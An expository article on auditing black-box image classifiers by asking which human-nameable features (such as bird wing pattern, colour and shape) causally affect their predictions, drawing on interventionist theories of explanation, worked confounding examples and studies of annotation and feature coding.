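# Explaining a Black-Box Image Classifier by the Features That Cause Its Predictions

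## What is explained, and why association is not enough

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers fit to large collections of labelled pictures without anyone writing down the rule that leads from the pixels to the label. If the classifier is a black box, outsiders can send it images and read the labels it returns, but they cannot inspect its internal workings. One way to explain such a model is to treat features that people can name, such as colour, pattern and shape, as possible causes of the label, and then find out which of them are causes.

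Suppose an auditor has to report on how a classifier names birds from photographs. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that independent auditors often have no access to the inside of a model because its owner has intellectual property to protect. This auditor can therefore only query the classifier, and wants to know whether it relies on a bird's colour, the pattern of its feathers or the shape of its wings and tail. A classifier that relies on colour is likely to do badly at dusk, and one that relies on wing shape may do badly with birds that have folded their wings.

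### Which label, and how many photographs

Every photograph in the audit has two labels. The true label, Y, is the kind of bird in the picture. The predicted label, Ŷ, is the class the classifier assigns to the picture, and is the one the auditor wants to explain. A streaked breast may be excellent evidence that a bird is a sparrow without affecting the classifier's prediction, which may depend heavily on twigs in the background that an ornithologist would ignore. Even a highly accurate classifier could be identifying most birds by their usual backgrounds. When the classifier labels a sparrow a warbler, the auditor still has a prediction to explain, even though the bird is not a warbler.

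A token-level explanation accounts for the label of one image, for example that the classifier called this bird a sparrow because of the streaks on its back. A type-level explanation relates kinds of features to predictions across a population of images, for example that changing the wing pattern in bird photographs changes how often the classifier predicts "sparrow". Many authors call these "local" and "global" explanations instead. Pixel-based causal explanations are token-level. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, search a single image for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to return the same label when all other pixels are masked. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, also look for pixels that are necessary for the label. When they masked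 a sufficient and necessary set in a photograph of a ladybug, the classifier predicted "leaf beetle".

The bird auditor's question is type-level. Sani and colleagues also work at that level, and find it hard to generalise about a classifier from the output of image-by-image methods such as LIME and SHAP, which highlight regions of a picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, add that type-level explanations are more useful for judging a model's overall robustness or deciding whether to deploy it.

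Across thousands of images, some features often occur together (birds with hooked beaks also tend to have strong claws), so a feature that only occurs alongside the cause can be mistaken for it. For a single image, the pixels determine the output, so there is no statistical association to misread. Goyal and colleagues consider type-level methods much more vulnerable to mistaking association for cause.

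### Why explanation has a direction

What would it take for wing pattern to explain the label? The most influential general answer in the twentieth century came from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that explaining a fact means deriving it from laws of nature and particular circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes the best-known objection to this answer, which uses a flagpole as its example.

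A pole of height h stands on level ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The equation can also be rearranged as h = s · tan θ to derive the pole's height from a measurement of its shadow. Both derivations are valid and use the same law, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way around.

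Like the equation, association is symmetric, so it does not identify which variable is the cause. Across a hundred flagpoles, the correlation between pole height and shadow length is the same whichever variable comes first.

A derivation can also rely on facts that do not help explain its conclusion. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives the example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does this gets pregnant, so it follows that he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not part of the reason.

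James Woodward, a philosopher of science, addresses both problems with interventions. An intervention on X is an outside manipulation of X that can change Y only by changing X. *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward 2022) gives a simple version of his condition, in which X causes Y if and only if an intervention on X is possible and some such intervention would change the value of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives a broader version that suits a classifier, in which X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X changes the probability distribution of Y. The distribution of Ŷ is the share of photographs that receive each label, so wing pattern helps to explain the predictions if intervening on it would change those shares.

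The test correctly shows that the flagpole's height affects its shadow, and not the reverse. With the sun at 45 degrees, sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to eight metres. Replacing the sun with a lamp at another angle changes the shadow again. A screen that keeps sunlight off the pole removes the shadow but leaves the pole's height unchanged. Salmon's pills also fail the test, because the man would not get pregnant without them either.

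Hempel knew about the flagpole example and did not think it refuted him. He attributed the preference for one direction of derivation to psychology, to what people happen to find illuminating. Pointing out that causes come before their effects would not have helped, since he in effect asked why the order in time should make one derivation explanatory and the other not. Woodward looks for the difference in the world, not in the person who wants the explanation, and it is hard to see how anyone's interests could affect what happens to a shadow when someone shortens the pole. He concedes that intervention is itself a causal notion, so his test will not satisfy a reader who is already puzzled about causal direction.

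When X and Y correlate, and the correlation is not an accident of the sample, the usual explanations are that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that something else causes both. Sani and colleagues rule out one of these for classifiers, because a classifier's output does not cause the content of the image. A feature that correlates with the output Ŷ therefore causes Ŷ, shares a cause with it, or both. The auditor's harder task is to tell these cases apart.

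### Cars and bicycles

Goyal and colleagues give an example of how explaining a classifier by association can go wrong. Cars and bicycles often appear together in the classifier's training photographs, with a correlation of 0.8. The classifier has learned to recognise bicycles from the bicycles themselves, so editing the cars out hardly changes its output for "bicycle". An explanation based on correlation is still liable to name cars as a reason for the label.

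A causal graph makes the situation easier to see. This is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, relative to the variables in the diagram. No chain of arrows may lead back to its own starting point. Suppose that the place where someone took the photograph, a city street or a country field, affects both whether there are cars in it and whether there are bicycles. Then the graph is

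car ← place → bicycle → Ŷ

The arrow from bicycle to Ŷ is shorthand, since a bicycle can affect the classifier only through the pixels. No arrow runs from car to Ŷ, but the two are associated because a photograph with a car is probably of a street, so it probably also contains a bicycle and therefore probably gets the label. The place is a common cause of the cars and the prediction. If the auditor's records cover neither the place nor the bicycles, the place is a hidden common cause, and the auditor can't tell from the records whether the association is due to the place or to an effect of the cars.

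This example uses invented numbers, chosen to fit the correlation of 0.8, to show how complete the resemblance can be. In a set of 2,000 photographs, 1,000 contain a bicycle and 1,000 contain a car. Classifier A responds only to bicycles, and predicts "bicycle" for 95 per cent of the photographs with a bicycle and 5 per cent of those without. Classifier B responds only to cars, and predicts "bicycle" for 86 per cent of the photographs with a car and 14 per cent of those without.

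| In the photograph | Photographs | A answers "bicycle" | B answers "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and car | 900 | 855 | 774 |
| Bicycle, no car | 100 | 95 | 14 |
| Car, no bicycle | 100 | 5 | 86 |
| Neither | 900 | 45 | 126 |

An auditor who records the cars but not the bicycles will get identical results for classifiers A and B. Both give the label to 860 of the 1,000 photographs with a car and 140 of the 1,000 without one, so the rates differ by 0.72. That difference is the effect of the cars in classifier B, but the cars have no effect in classifier A.

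An intervention distinguishes the two classifiers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(car = 0) for setting the variable "car" to 0 regardless of what would otherwise determine it. In the graph, this removes the arrow from place to car and keeps the other arrows. Selecting the photographs that have no car is different. Most of those photographs show fields and few contain bicycles, whereas removing the cars by hand leaves every bicycle in place.

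The average causal effect of a feature Z on the prediction is the difference between the average predictions under two settings of the feature, z and z′:

E[Ŷ | do(z)] − E[Ŷ | do(z′)]

E stands for the average over the population, and here Ŷ is 1 when the classifier predicts "bicycle" and 0 otherwise. With the cars removed from all 2,000 photographs, classifier A still predicts "bicycle" for 950 of the 1,000 with a bicycle and 50 of the 1,000 without, an average of 0.5. With a car in every photograph, the average is also 0.5, so the average causal effect of cars on classifier A is 0. The same calculation for bicycles gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. For classifier B, the effect of cars is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, and the effect of bicycles is 0.

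The difference appears when conditions change. In a town that bans cars but keeps its bicycles, half of the photographs might still show a bicycle. An auditor relying on the association would predict that each classifier will label about 14 per cent of the photographs "bicycle". This prediction would be correct for B, but A would give that label to 50 per cent of them.

Averaging can also hide an effect. If cars made the label more likely on streets and less likely in fields, and these changes balanced over the population, the average causal effect would be 0. Cars would still be a cause by Woodward's standard, because intervening on them in a street scene would change the distribution of Ŷ. A nonzero average effect therefore shows that a feature is a cause, but an average effect of 0 does not rule this out.

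With fuller records, the auditor can make some progress without altering any photographs. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any more information about the other. Among photographs with a bicycle, classifier A gives the label to 855 of the 900 that also have a car and 95 of the 100 that do not, which is 95 per cent in both cases. Among photographs without a bicycle, it gives the label to 5 per cent, with or without a car. Cars and Ŷ are therefore independent given bicycles, and the association of 0.72 disappears. With classifier B, the association remains. Among photographs with a bicycle, it gives the label to 86 per cent of those with a car and 14 per cent of those without. Different causal graphs imply different patterns of conditional independence, so these patterns are evidence about the graph.

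All this depends on someone having noted the bicycles. Sani and colleagues stress that a person who chooses the features for an explanation cannot in general know whether the list is complete. Their example is lighting, which a user might leave out without suspecting that it matters. In their account of how images arise, the true label is also a common cause of the features. A bird's species influences both its wing pattern and its beak, so even if the classifier uses only wing pattern, beak shape will very likely be associated with Ŷ.

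Woodward's condition concerns what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out, so an auditor can arrive at a causal claim in two ways. One is to learn it from images whose features people have annotated, as Sani and colleagues do with the FCI algorithm. The other is to change the feature in the images and query the classifier again, as Goyal and colleagues do to estimate what they call the Causal Concept Effect.

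## Choosing and coding the features

Someone has to decide which features to consider and how to record them before an auditor can learn causes from annotated images, or edit a feature and query the classifier again. Those decisions can determine whether the auditor identifies wing colour as a cause of the predictions.

### Why features and not pixels

The classifier works on pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 50,000 of them, and changing one will hardly ever change the label. In an example from Sani and colleagues, editing a single background pixel in a photograph of a bird has no effect, but replacing the whole background may change the prediction dramatically. A classifier may also respond to a property that no single pixel has, such as how much the brightness varies across a region.

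Two features can also occupy the same pixels. Wing shape and wing pattern both appear in the wing, so when Sani and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to their bird classifier, they could not tell from a highlighted wing which of the two mattered. The same problem occurs in chest X-rays, where fluid around a lung and air around it are different conditions that can affect the same part of the image.

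People can misread highlighted pixels even in an easy case. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with pictures that contained both an object and a caption, such as a cab with the word "cab" below it. One classifier used only the object and another used only the caption, and 50 participants had to work out which was which. When they saw maps of the important pixels, 52 per cent got it right, about what guessing would achieve, but they almost always got it right when they saw scores for named concepts. Pixel maps should have done better on a task this simple, although the experimenters had also developed the concept scores, and few real classifiers depend so completely on one feature.

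Features are still made of pixels. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) say that pixels constitute a feature rather than cause it, just as atoms constitute a table. Changing a wing's pattern requires changing pixels, some of which also belong to the wing's shape. To intervene on the pattern alone, an auditor needs an image with a different pattern but the same shape. Chalupka and colleagues accept that for some pairs of features no such image exists.

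### From 312 attributes to 26

Sani and colleagues took their features from the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the bird has a hooked bill. They merged the attributes into 26 features with several values each. Sixteen are colours of some part of the bird, five are patterns, three are shapes, and the other two are body size and bill length.

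The back-pattern feature, for example, merges four of the original attributes, which record whether the back is solid, spotted, striped or multi-coloured. It has one code for each pattern, plus a code for "missing".

| Solid | Spotted | Striped | Multi-coloured | Merged back pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| no | yes | no | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | no | 3 |
| no | no | no | yes | 4 |
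| – | – | – | – | 0 (missing) |

Feature values are merged because there are too few photographs. To test whether wing shape and the prediction are conditionally independent, an algorithm has to compare photographs that agree on other features, and Sani and colleagues let it hold up to four of these fixed at once. Four features with five values each have 625 combinations. Their selection of 3,538 photographs would average fewer than six per combination, and these would still have to be divided by wing shape and predicted label. With finer values, many combinations would have no photographs.

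Sani and colleagues call the merged features ordinal, but the order of the codes has no meaning. For body size, 1 is large, 2 is small, 3 is very large, 4 is medium and 5 is very small. This doesn't affect the chi-squared test they used, which treats the codes only as names, but a test that relied on their order would give wrong results.

The code for "missing" needs more care because it carries information about pose. A back pattern, for example, can be missing because the bird is facing the camera. If people mostly photograph terns in flight and wrens on a perch, "wing shape missing" will be more common among wrens. That code could then be associated with the prediction even if the classifier ignores wing shape.

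### How a colour group can hide an effect

In the main text, Sani and colleagues write that they put dark colours such as grey, black and brown in one group and warm colours such as red, yellow and orange in another. In the appendix, however, blue, yellow and red form one group, and orange is grouped with green, purple, pink, buff and iridescent. These look like a painter's primary and secondary colours, with a few extras. The appendix is probably the better record of what they ran, since they wrote it so that others could reproduce the work.

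The difference could change the result. Suppose a classifier responds only to wing colour, with these invented numbers:

| Wing colour | Code in the appendix | Photographs | Predicted "warbler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Blue | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Green | 2 | 200 | 100 |

Changing the wings from blue to yellow raises the rate from 10 to 90 per cent. But both codes have a rate of 50 per cent, so the coded feature is independent of the prediction and the auditor wrongly concludes that wing colour does not matter. Grouping the warm colours together would have separated yellow from blue and revealed the effect.

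The hidden effect may also be wrongly attributed to another feature. Suppose that 90 of the yellow-winged birds have needle-shaped bills and 10 have hooked ones, while 10 of the blue-winged birds have needle-shaped bills and 90 have hooked ones. Within code 1, the classifier then predicts "warbler" for 82 of the 100 birds with needle-shaped bills (81 yellow, 1 blue) and 18 of the 100 with hooked bills (9 yellow, 9 blue). Bill shape appears to make a large difference even when the auditor holds the coded wing colour fixed, although this classifier does not use bill shape.

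Sani and colleagues conclude that wing shape and wing pattern are important to their classifier and that wing colour is not. But they coded colour as four broad groups and a code for "missing", so their conclusion about colour applies only to those categories and leaves open whether the classifier distinguishes a yellow wing from a blue one.

### Errors in the annotations

The codes can be no more accurate than the attributes behind them, which came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 of the attributes that other researchers often use. Only one worker annotated each photograph, so the annotations can't be checked against another worker's. Some workers described parts that weren't visible. For one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker also filled in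 attributes of the body and tail, perhaps from what such birds usually look like.

A common remedy is to take a majority vote within each species and give every photograph of that species the same attributes. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-level labels agree with the workers' labels for about 82 per cent of the pairs of photograph and attribute. Keeping only the labels the workers were most certain about raised agreement to just 84 per cent and discarded nearly half of the data. The remaining 18 per cent is not an error rate for either set of labels, because a female or young bird can differ from most of its species. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked an attribute as present and the vote removed it. Voting therefore removes real variation along with mistakes. It also makes every attribute depend only on the species, so an auditor cannot separate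 the effect of a striped wing from the effect of anything else the species has.

Workers' labels agree least with species labels for attributes that are hard to see, and agreement is among the lowest for wings and tails. This matters for the bird classifier because wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape are the features that Sani and colleagues most consistently identified as possible causes. Random labelling mistakes would be more likely to hide real causes than to create false ones, but mistakes that depend on the bird's pose or species could do either. For example, if a worker recognises a wren and fills in a typical wren's wing, the label reflects the species rather than the wing in the image.

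### Features that determine each other

In the original coding, a "yes" for solid back implies a "no" for spotted back. Sani and colleagues assume that no feature in their list has a value that always determines the value of another. Merging the four back patterns into one feature removes this dependency.

Chalupka and colleagues give the extreme case: "x and 2x cannot be two distinct causal variables". Suppose a list of features includes wing length in both centimetres and inches, and the classifier responds to wing length. Among birds with the same length in centimetres, the length in inches does not vary, so it has no association with the prediction. The same is true with the units swapped. An algorithm that disconnects a feature from the prediction whenever it finds them conditionally independent would disconnect both, and the explanation would omit the true cause.

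The merged list still has some near-duplicates. It contains upperparts colour and back colour as separate features, though a bird with a brown back usually has brown upperparts. Neither colour fully determines the other, but the more strongly they are correlated, the fewer photographs there are in which one varies and the other does not. Any test that separates their effects has to rely on those photographs.

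### Leaving out a feature that matters

Removing a feature that matters can hide the effect of the others. Suppose a classifier predicts "sparrow" for streaked birds in bright light and for plain birds in dim light, and that half the photographs of each kind of bird are dim. An auditor who has recorded both features can predict every label. Without a record of the lighting, the auditor sees only that streaked and plain birds each get the label half the time, so streaking seems irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues show that the same can happen with any number of features. In their example, the output depends on whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no features are present, and an auditor who leaves out just one of them can only guess.

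An unrecorded feature can also be a hidden common cause, like the place in the example of the cars and bicycles. If workers mark more eyes as black in dim photographs, and dimness affects the classifier's predictions, the recorded eye colour will be associated with those predictions. FCI allows for hidden common causes, but it cannot identify lighting as the missing feature.

Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that gives some warning:

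completeness = (accuracy from the features − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

The first accuracy is the best that any model can achieve from the features alone. A score of 1 means that the features are sufficient to match the classifier, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. Results from Saralajew and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this score. Their best model identified the species from the workers' attributes alone in 37.5 per cent of cases, while image models that are supposed to reason through these attributes often exceed 70 per cent. Chance is 0.5 per cent with 200 species, so the attributes would score about 0.53 against a model with 70 per cent accuracy. Some of the shortfall must be due to annotation errors and to yes-or-no labels that discard differences of degree. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a list drawn from these attributes covers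 everything a bird classifier uses.

### Learning the features from images

Annotation is slow, and people can annotate only the features they have thought of. Chalupka and colleagues propose finding the relevant features by dividing images into classes according to some behaviour T, such as whether a neuron fires or a person gives a certain answer. Two images are in the same observational class if T is equally probable when either one occurs. They are in the same causal class if T is equally probable after someone edits the pixels to produce either one, changing nothing else.

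In their main example, a hidden variable H puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes T more likely. A horizontal bar makes T more likely by itself. With invented probabilities, and H present half the time, the classes look like this:

| Bars in the image | Probability of T when the image occurs | Probability of T after an edit produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical | 0.40 | 0.25 |
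| Horizontal | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The images fall into four observational classes but only two causal classes, because drawing a vertical bar does not affect H. The visual cause of T is whatever distinguishes the causal classes, which here is the horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove that causal classes are almost always made up of whole observational classes. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as equal probabilities in the second and third rows of the middle column. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class.

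They also train a "manipulator function", which finds the most similar image in a different causal class. In an experiment with bars like these, the first version failed to change the behaviour in almost 40 per cent of attempts. After twenty rounds of making edits and checking the results, it failed in about 6 per cent and had learned not to change the vertical bars.

Unfortunately, this approach has little to offer when the behaviour is a classifier's own output. The two probabilities for an image i are

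P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | edit to i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h)

The observational and causal classes differ only if h, the value of H, affects T other than through the image. A classifier computes Ŷ from the pixels alone, so P(Ŷ | i, h) equals P(Ŷ | i), and both sums reduce to it. The two sets of classes are therefore the same. For a classifier with nine labels, the classes are the nine sets of images that share a label, which the auditor could already find by querying the classifier.

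The manipulator function then searches for the smallest edit that changes the label. Sani and colleagues considered using it but found another problem. Given a photograph of an oriole, it would return a slightly different photograph, and the differences would not usually match any part of a bird that a person could name and look for in other images.

### Learned factors

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, get closer to something nameable by training a second model that generates images. It builds each image from a short list of numbers, called latent factors, some of which (α) are supposed to affect the classifier and others (β) are not. Training looks for the generator that maximises

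C(α, Ŷ) + λ · D

C measures how much information the α factors carry about the classifier's output, D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones, and λ sets the balance between them. C is mutual information, which measures association, but the model generates the factors independently of one another, so no common cause within the model can produce a misleading association.

They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one α factor and seven β factors. Varying α gradually closed or opened the loops that distinguish the digits and changed the label accordingly, while varying the β factors altered features such as slant and thickness without changing the label. With pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing an α factor with a random value considerably reduced the classifier's accuracy, but replacing a β factor this way made almost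 no difference.

The experiments required no annotation, but the method has requirements that many auditors cannot meet. It needs the probability the classifier assigns to each class and the gradients, which describe how those probabilities respond to tiny changes in each pixel. A service that returns only a label supplies neither. The factors also come without names, so someone has to look at a row of images, see what changes along it, and choose a name such as "loops". This is easy with a 3 and an 8. It is harder with birds, because bill, wings and plumage tend to vary together from species to species. A factor that is independent of the other factors may well change several of these features at once and have no obvious name.

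Sani and colleagues encountered similar problems with other techniques. Some compress medical images into a few numbers that improve a classifier but may not mean anything to a doctor. Another uses an object-detection network, which requires someone to first label the objects it learns from. They conclude that the more a method learns its features from data, the less likely people are to be able to interpret them. They also think human judgement may be desirable in choosing features, since an auditor looking for a particular bias needs a feature that corresponds to it.

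### Features proposed by vision-language models

Since at least 2023, researchers have also used models that handle both images and text. These produce features that already have names, which removes the most awkward step in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method. In *OCCAM*, Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) have one such model list the features it finds in each image, without a fixed vocabulary. A second model then tries to outline each feature. They discard any feature it cannot outline and test the rest by removing them from the image. They obtained usable features for 99.6 per cent of the images in one large collection.

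A feature can have a name and still be unsuitable for a causal graph. In Russo and colleagues' example, the strongest features for one class include "macaw", "parrot", "avian" and "plumage". Every macaw is a parrot and every parrot is avian, so these features determine each other in a way that Sani and colleagues have to exclude. Requiring features to have outlines also causes difficulties, because lighting has none, and wing shape and wing pattern share one. A method that works on regions therefore brings back the original problem with pixels.

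Much of the other evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, classifiers designed to predict named features first and then derive the label from them. Their designers need the same kinds of lists and annotations as an auditor does, although these models are not black boxes in the auditor's sense. *V2C-CBM* (2025) warns that features written by language models can be wordy and may not describe anything visible. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares annotations by vision-language models with existing ones on several datasets, including CUB, and finds that classifiers trained on the vision-language models' annotations predict labels well but features badly. It also raises the possibility that a long enough list preserves information about the label even if its features are meaningless. If so, a high completeness score would be weak evidence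 that a machine-written list contains the right features.

A network trained on human annotations may not measure the named feature either. Saralajew and colleagues trained one to score each attribute from small patches of the photograph, and checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part of the bird. With species-level labels, the patch was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head and bill attributes, 21 per cent of wing attributes and 1 per cent of tail attributes. The network was often using the head to judge the rest of the bird. Training on the workers' labels raised the figures to 39 per cent for wings and 8 per cent for tails. An auditor who relied on such a network for annotations could easily attribute an effect of the head to the wing.

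A small amount of human work may improve annotations considerably. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combine a vision-language model with expert annotations of a few images, and extend the experts' judgements to images that the model represents as similar. They report more accurate features than the vision-language approach achieves alone, even when experts annotate only 1 per cent of the data. For a collection the size of CUB, that would be about 118 photographs. The experts would still have to decide which features to annotate, including whether to annotate lighting.

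## What it means for a feature to cause a prediction

A classifier computes its label from pixels, and wing pattern is not one of its inputs, so an auditor who calls wing pattern a cause of the prediction has to explain how it could be one. Sani and colleagues gave different explanations in an earlier version of their paper and in the version they published in 2025.

### From the bird to the label

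The 2025 account is a structural causal model, a list of equations that gives the direct causes of each variable. In outline:

Y = ε_Y

Zᵢ = fᵢ(Y, other features, εᵢ)

X = g(Z₁, …, Zₛ, ε_X)

Ŷ = f(X)

The equations follow the order of events, starting with the bird's species, Y. The species influences features such as wing pattern and bill shape, and features may influence one another. The features then affect the photograph, X. The last equation is the classifier, which receives only the pixels. Each ε stands for all other influences on a variable, such as chance differences between two wrens or camera noise.

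To intervene on wing pattern, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recomputes the equations that depend on it. Changing a plain wing to a striped one changes the pixels, which may change the label. Wing pattern can therefore cause Ŷ by Woodward's standard even though the classifier never receives it as an input. The auditor can compute the last equation by querying the classifier, but nobody can write down g, which represents the whole process that turns a bird into a file of pixels.

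### How a fixed function can have hidden common causes

Since Ŷ depends only on X, nothing can confound the relation between the pixels and the label. But the auditor is relating the label to features, and a hidden common cause can affect both a feature and the label, acting on the label through the photograph.

Suppose a classifier responds only to body size, and the auditor has recorded wing shape but not size. Wing shape can then be associated with the label in two ways:

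wing shape ← body size → X → Ŷ

wing shape ← species → body size → X → Ŷ

The upper route exists if larger birds tend to have broader wings. The lower route exists even if size doesn't affect wing shape, because each species has a typical size and a typical wing shape. Controlling for body size would block both routes, since wing shape makes no difference to this classifier among birds of the same size. Controlling only for species would leave the upper route open.

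Holding the pixels fixed doesn't help, even though they also lie on both routes. Identical photographs always get the same label, so Ŷ doesn't vary among them and every feature, even body size, would look irrelevant. Goyal and colleagues also warn against conditioning on the pixels, because the pixels are effects of the features.

If lighting affects the label but isn't recorded, it creates a misleading association only when it varies with the recorded features, as it would if people photographed terns over bright water and wrens in the undergrowth.

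### The earlier model, with the pixels first

The earlier version of the paper has the order the other way round:

Zᵢ = hᵢ(X, νᵢ)

Ŷ ≈ r(Z₁, …, Zₛ, ε)

Here each feature is a function of the pixels plus a random error, νᵢ, and a simpler function of the features approximates the classifier. The auditor has recorded only some of these features. Sani and colleagues described the resulting graph as an "intentionally coarse approximation" of how the classifier works. They hoped that an accurate bird classifier would internally represent something like wing shape, but a classifier could be accurate without doing so if it identified birds by their backgrounds.

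Taken literally, the earlier equations have an awkward consequence. If the pixels determine both the features and the label, the graph is

feature ← X → Ŷ

and no feature causes any prediction. The pixels are a common cause of both, and an auditor would know this before looking at any data. One way out is to treat a feature as made of pixels, as Chalupka and colleagues do, so that changing the feature simply is changing the pixels. The auditor then has to decide which pixels to change, and that turns out to be a hard question.

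The 2025 model avoids the consequence by treating features as properties of the bird, which has its wing pattern before anyone takes the photograph. The earlier order still suits a few features. Goyal and colleagues include "brightness above some threshold" among their examples of concepts, and a picture's brightness is a property of its pixels. It depends partly on the light at the scene, but brightening the file afterwards also changes it.

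### Annotations come from the image

The new order does not settle everything, because the auditor has no access to the bird. What the auditor has is a table of annotations, and crowd workers produced those by looking at the photographs. For the chest X-rays, Sani and colleagues took the features from radiologists' written reports, which also depend on the image. So the recorded feature, A, is an effect of the pixels:

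Z → X → A, and X → Ŷ

Changing an image's annotation from "striped" to "solid" in the table does not change the label the classifier returns, so the annotation does not cause the prediction. This raises the question of how a graph that contains only annotations and predictions could show what causes the prediction.

The best reply is that the annotation stands for a property of the photographed object. A scientist can use a table of thermometer readings to find out that warmth melts ice, even though the readings themselves don't melt it. Similarly, the annotation "striped" records a property of the bird's wing, and the causal claim is about the wing.

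This reply is convincing when the readings are accurate, but errors in one feature's readings can distort the apparent effect of another. Classifier A from the bicycle example responds to bicycles and ignores cars. With perfect annotations, it gives the label to 95 per cent of the photographs with a bicycle, whether or not there is also a car. Suppose instead that workers record every car correctly but get bicycles wrong in a random 10 per cent of the photographs. Among the photographs marked as containing a bicycle, the classifier now gives the label to 94 per cent of those with a car and only 50 per cent of those without. This happens because most photographs without a car have no bicycle either, so half of the 180 marked as having a bicycle but no car are mistakes. An auditor who holds the bicycle annotation fixed will wrongly conclude that cars matter. Random mistakes in annotating a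 feature can thus hide its real effect and also make it a poor control for other features.

The code "back pattern missing" can describe how the bird was sitting, but not the bird itself, because every bird has a back pattern, even one that faces the camera. An intervention on this feature would therefore have to turn the bird around as well as change its feathers.

### Changing the world or editing the image

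Even if the annotations are perfect, there are two things an auditor could mean by intervening on a feature. Fluid around a lung, called effusion, can press on the lung and cause part of it to collapse, which is called atelectasis. Suppose a pneumonia classifier responds only to the collapse:

effusion → atelectasis → X → Ŷ

Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia from collapsed lung tissue in an X-ray and does not use effusion, the fluid around the lung that can make it collapse. Whether effusion causes the predictions then depends on whether we intervene on the patient or on the image. If doctors drain the fluid before it does any harm, fewer patients will have a collapsed lung, and the classifier will predict pneumonia less often. If someone instead erases only the fluid from the finished X-rays, no prediction will change.

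In the 2025 model of Sani and colleagues, features influence one another, so an intervention on effusion carries over to atelectasis. Goyal and colleagues write their intervention differently:

(C₀, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

C₀ = a

I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

All the concepts, C₀ to Cₖ, get their values together. The intervention then overwrites one of them, and g produces the image, I. Changing effusion therefore leaves atelectasis at the value it already had, as editing an X-ray would. Goyal and colleagues point out that this assumes one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and that the assumption may fail when concepts exclude each other, since a wing cannot become striped and also remain solid.

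In the definition of the Causal Concept Effect, g can be either the natural process that produces photographs or a controlled one, such as pasting a fixed picture of a car into an existing photograph. The definition refers to g partly because this choice can affect the result. For example, a pasted car might cover a bicycle and so change the prediction of a classifier that ignores cars.

Which intervention matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. A hospital that plans to treat effusion earlier needs to know how the predictions will change when its patients change. A radiologist who asks whether the classifier uses the fluid in the image needs to know how editing the image changes the prediction. Even when both interventions have an effect, the sizes of the effects can differ.

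In annotated X-rays of patients with an effusion, the fluid has already had time to affect the lung, for example by causing part of it to collapse (atelectasis). A causal graph learned from such records therefore describes causes in patients. If the records omit atelectasis, the graph may show effusion as a direct cause of the prediction, even though the classifier ignores the fluid.

### When an intervention is ambiguous

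"Make the solid wing striped" is an incomplete instruction. The stripes could be thin or wide, pale or dark, and along the feathers or across them. Each choice changes different pixels, and the classifier may respond to some changes and not others.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the general problem with an example from medicine. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. Their invented numbers are:

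| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an example where a doctor sets total cholesterol to medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 if the treatment raises HDL and 0.8 if it raises LDL. The example's figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so the same change in total cholesterol can prevent heart disease or promote it. A manipulation is called ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

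Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the doctor's question. The most informative is the full set of possible effects, 0.1 and 0.8. One could also assign probabilities to the ways of reaching the medium level and average the effects, or reply "can't tell". The fourth answer, a single number without any warning, is misleading, and a randomised trial would produce that answer. A trial of one drug would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on patients' hearts. An auditor who uses one editing program to put stripes on wings has much the same problem, because another program might add stripes in a way that affects the classifier differently.

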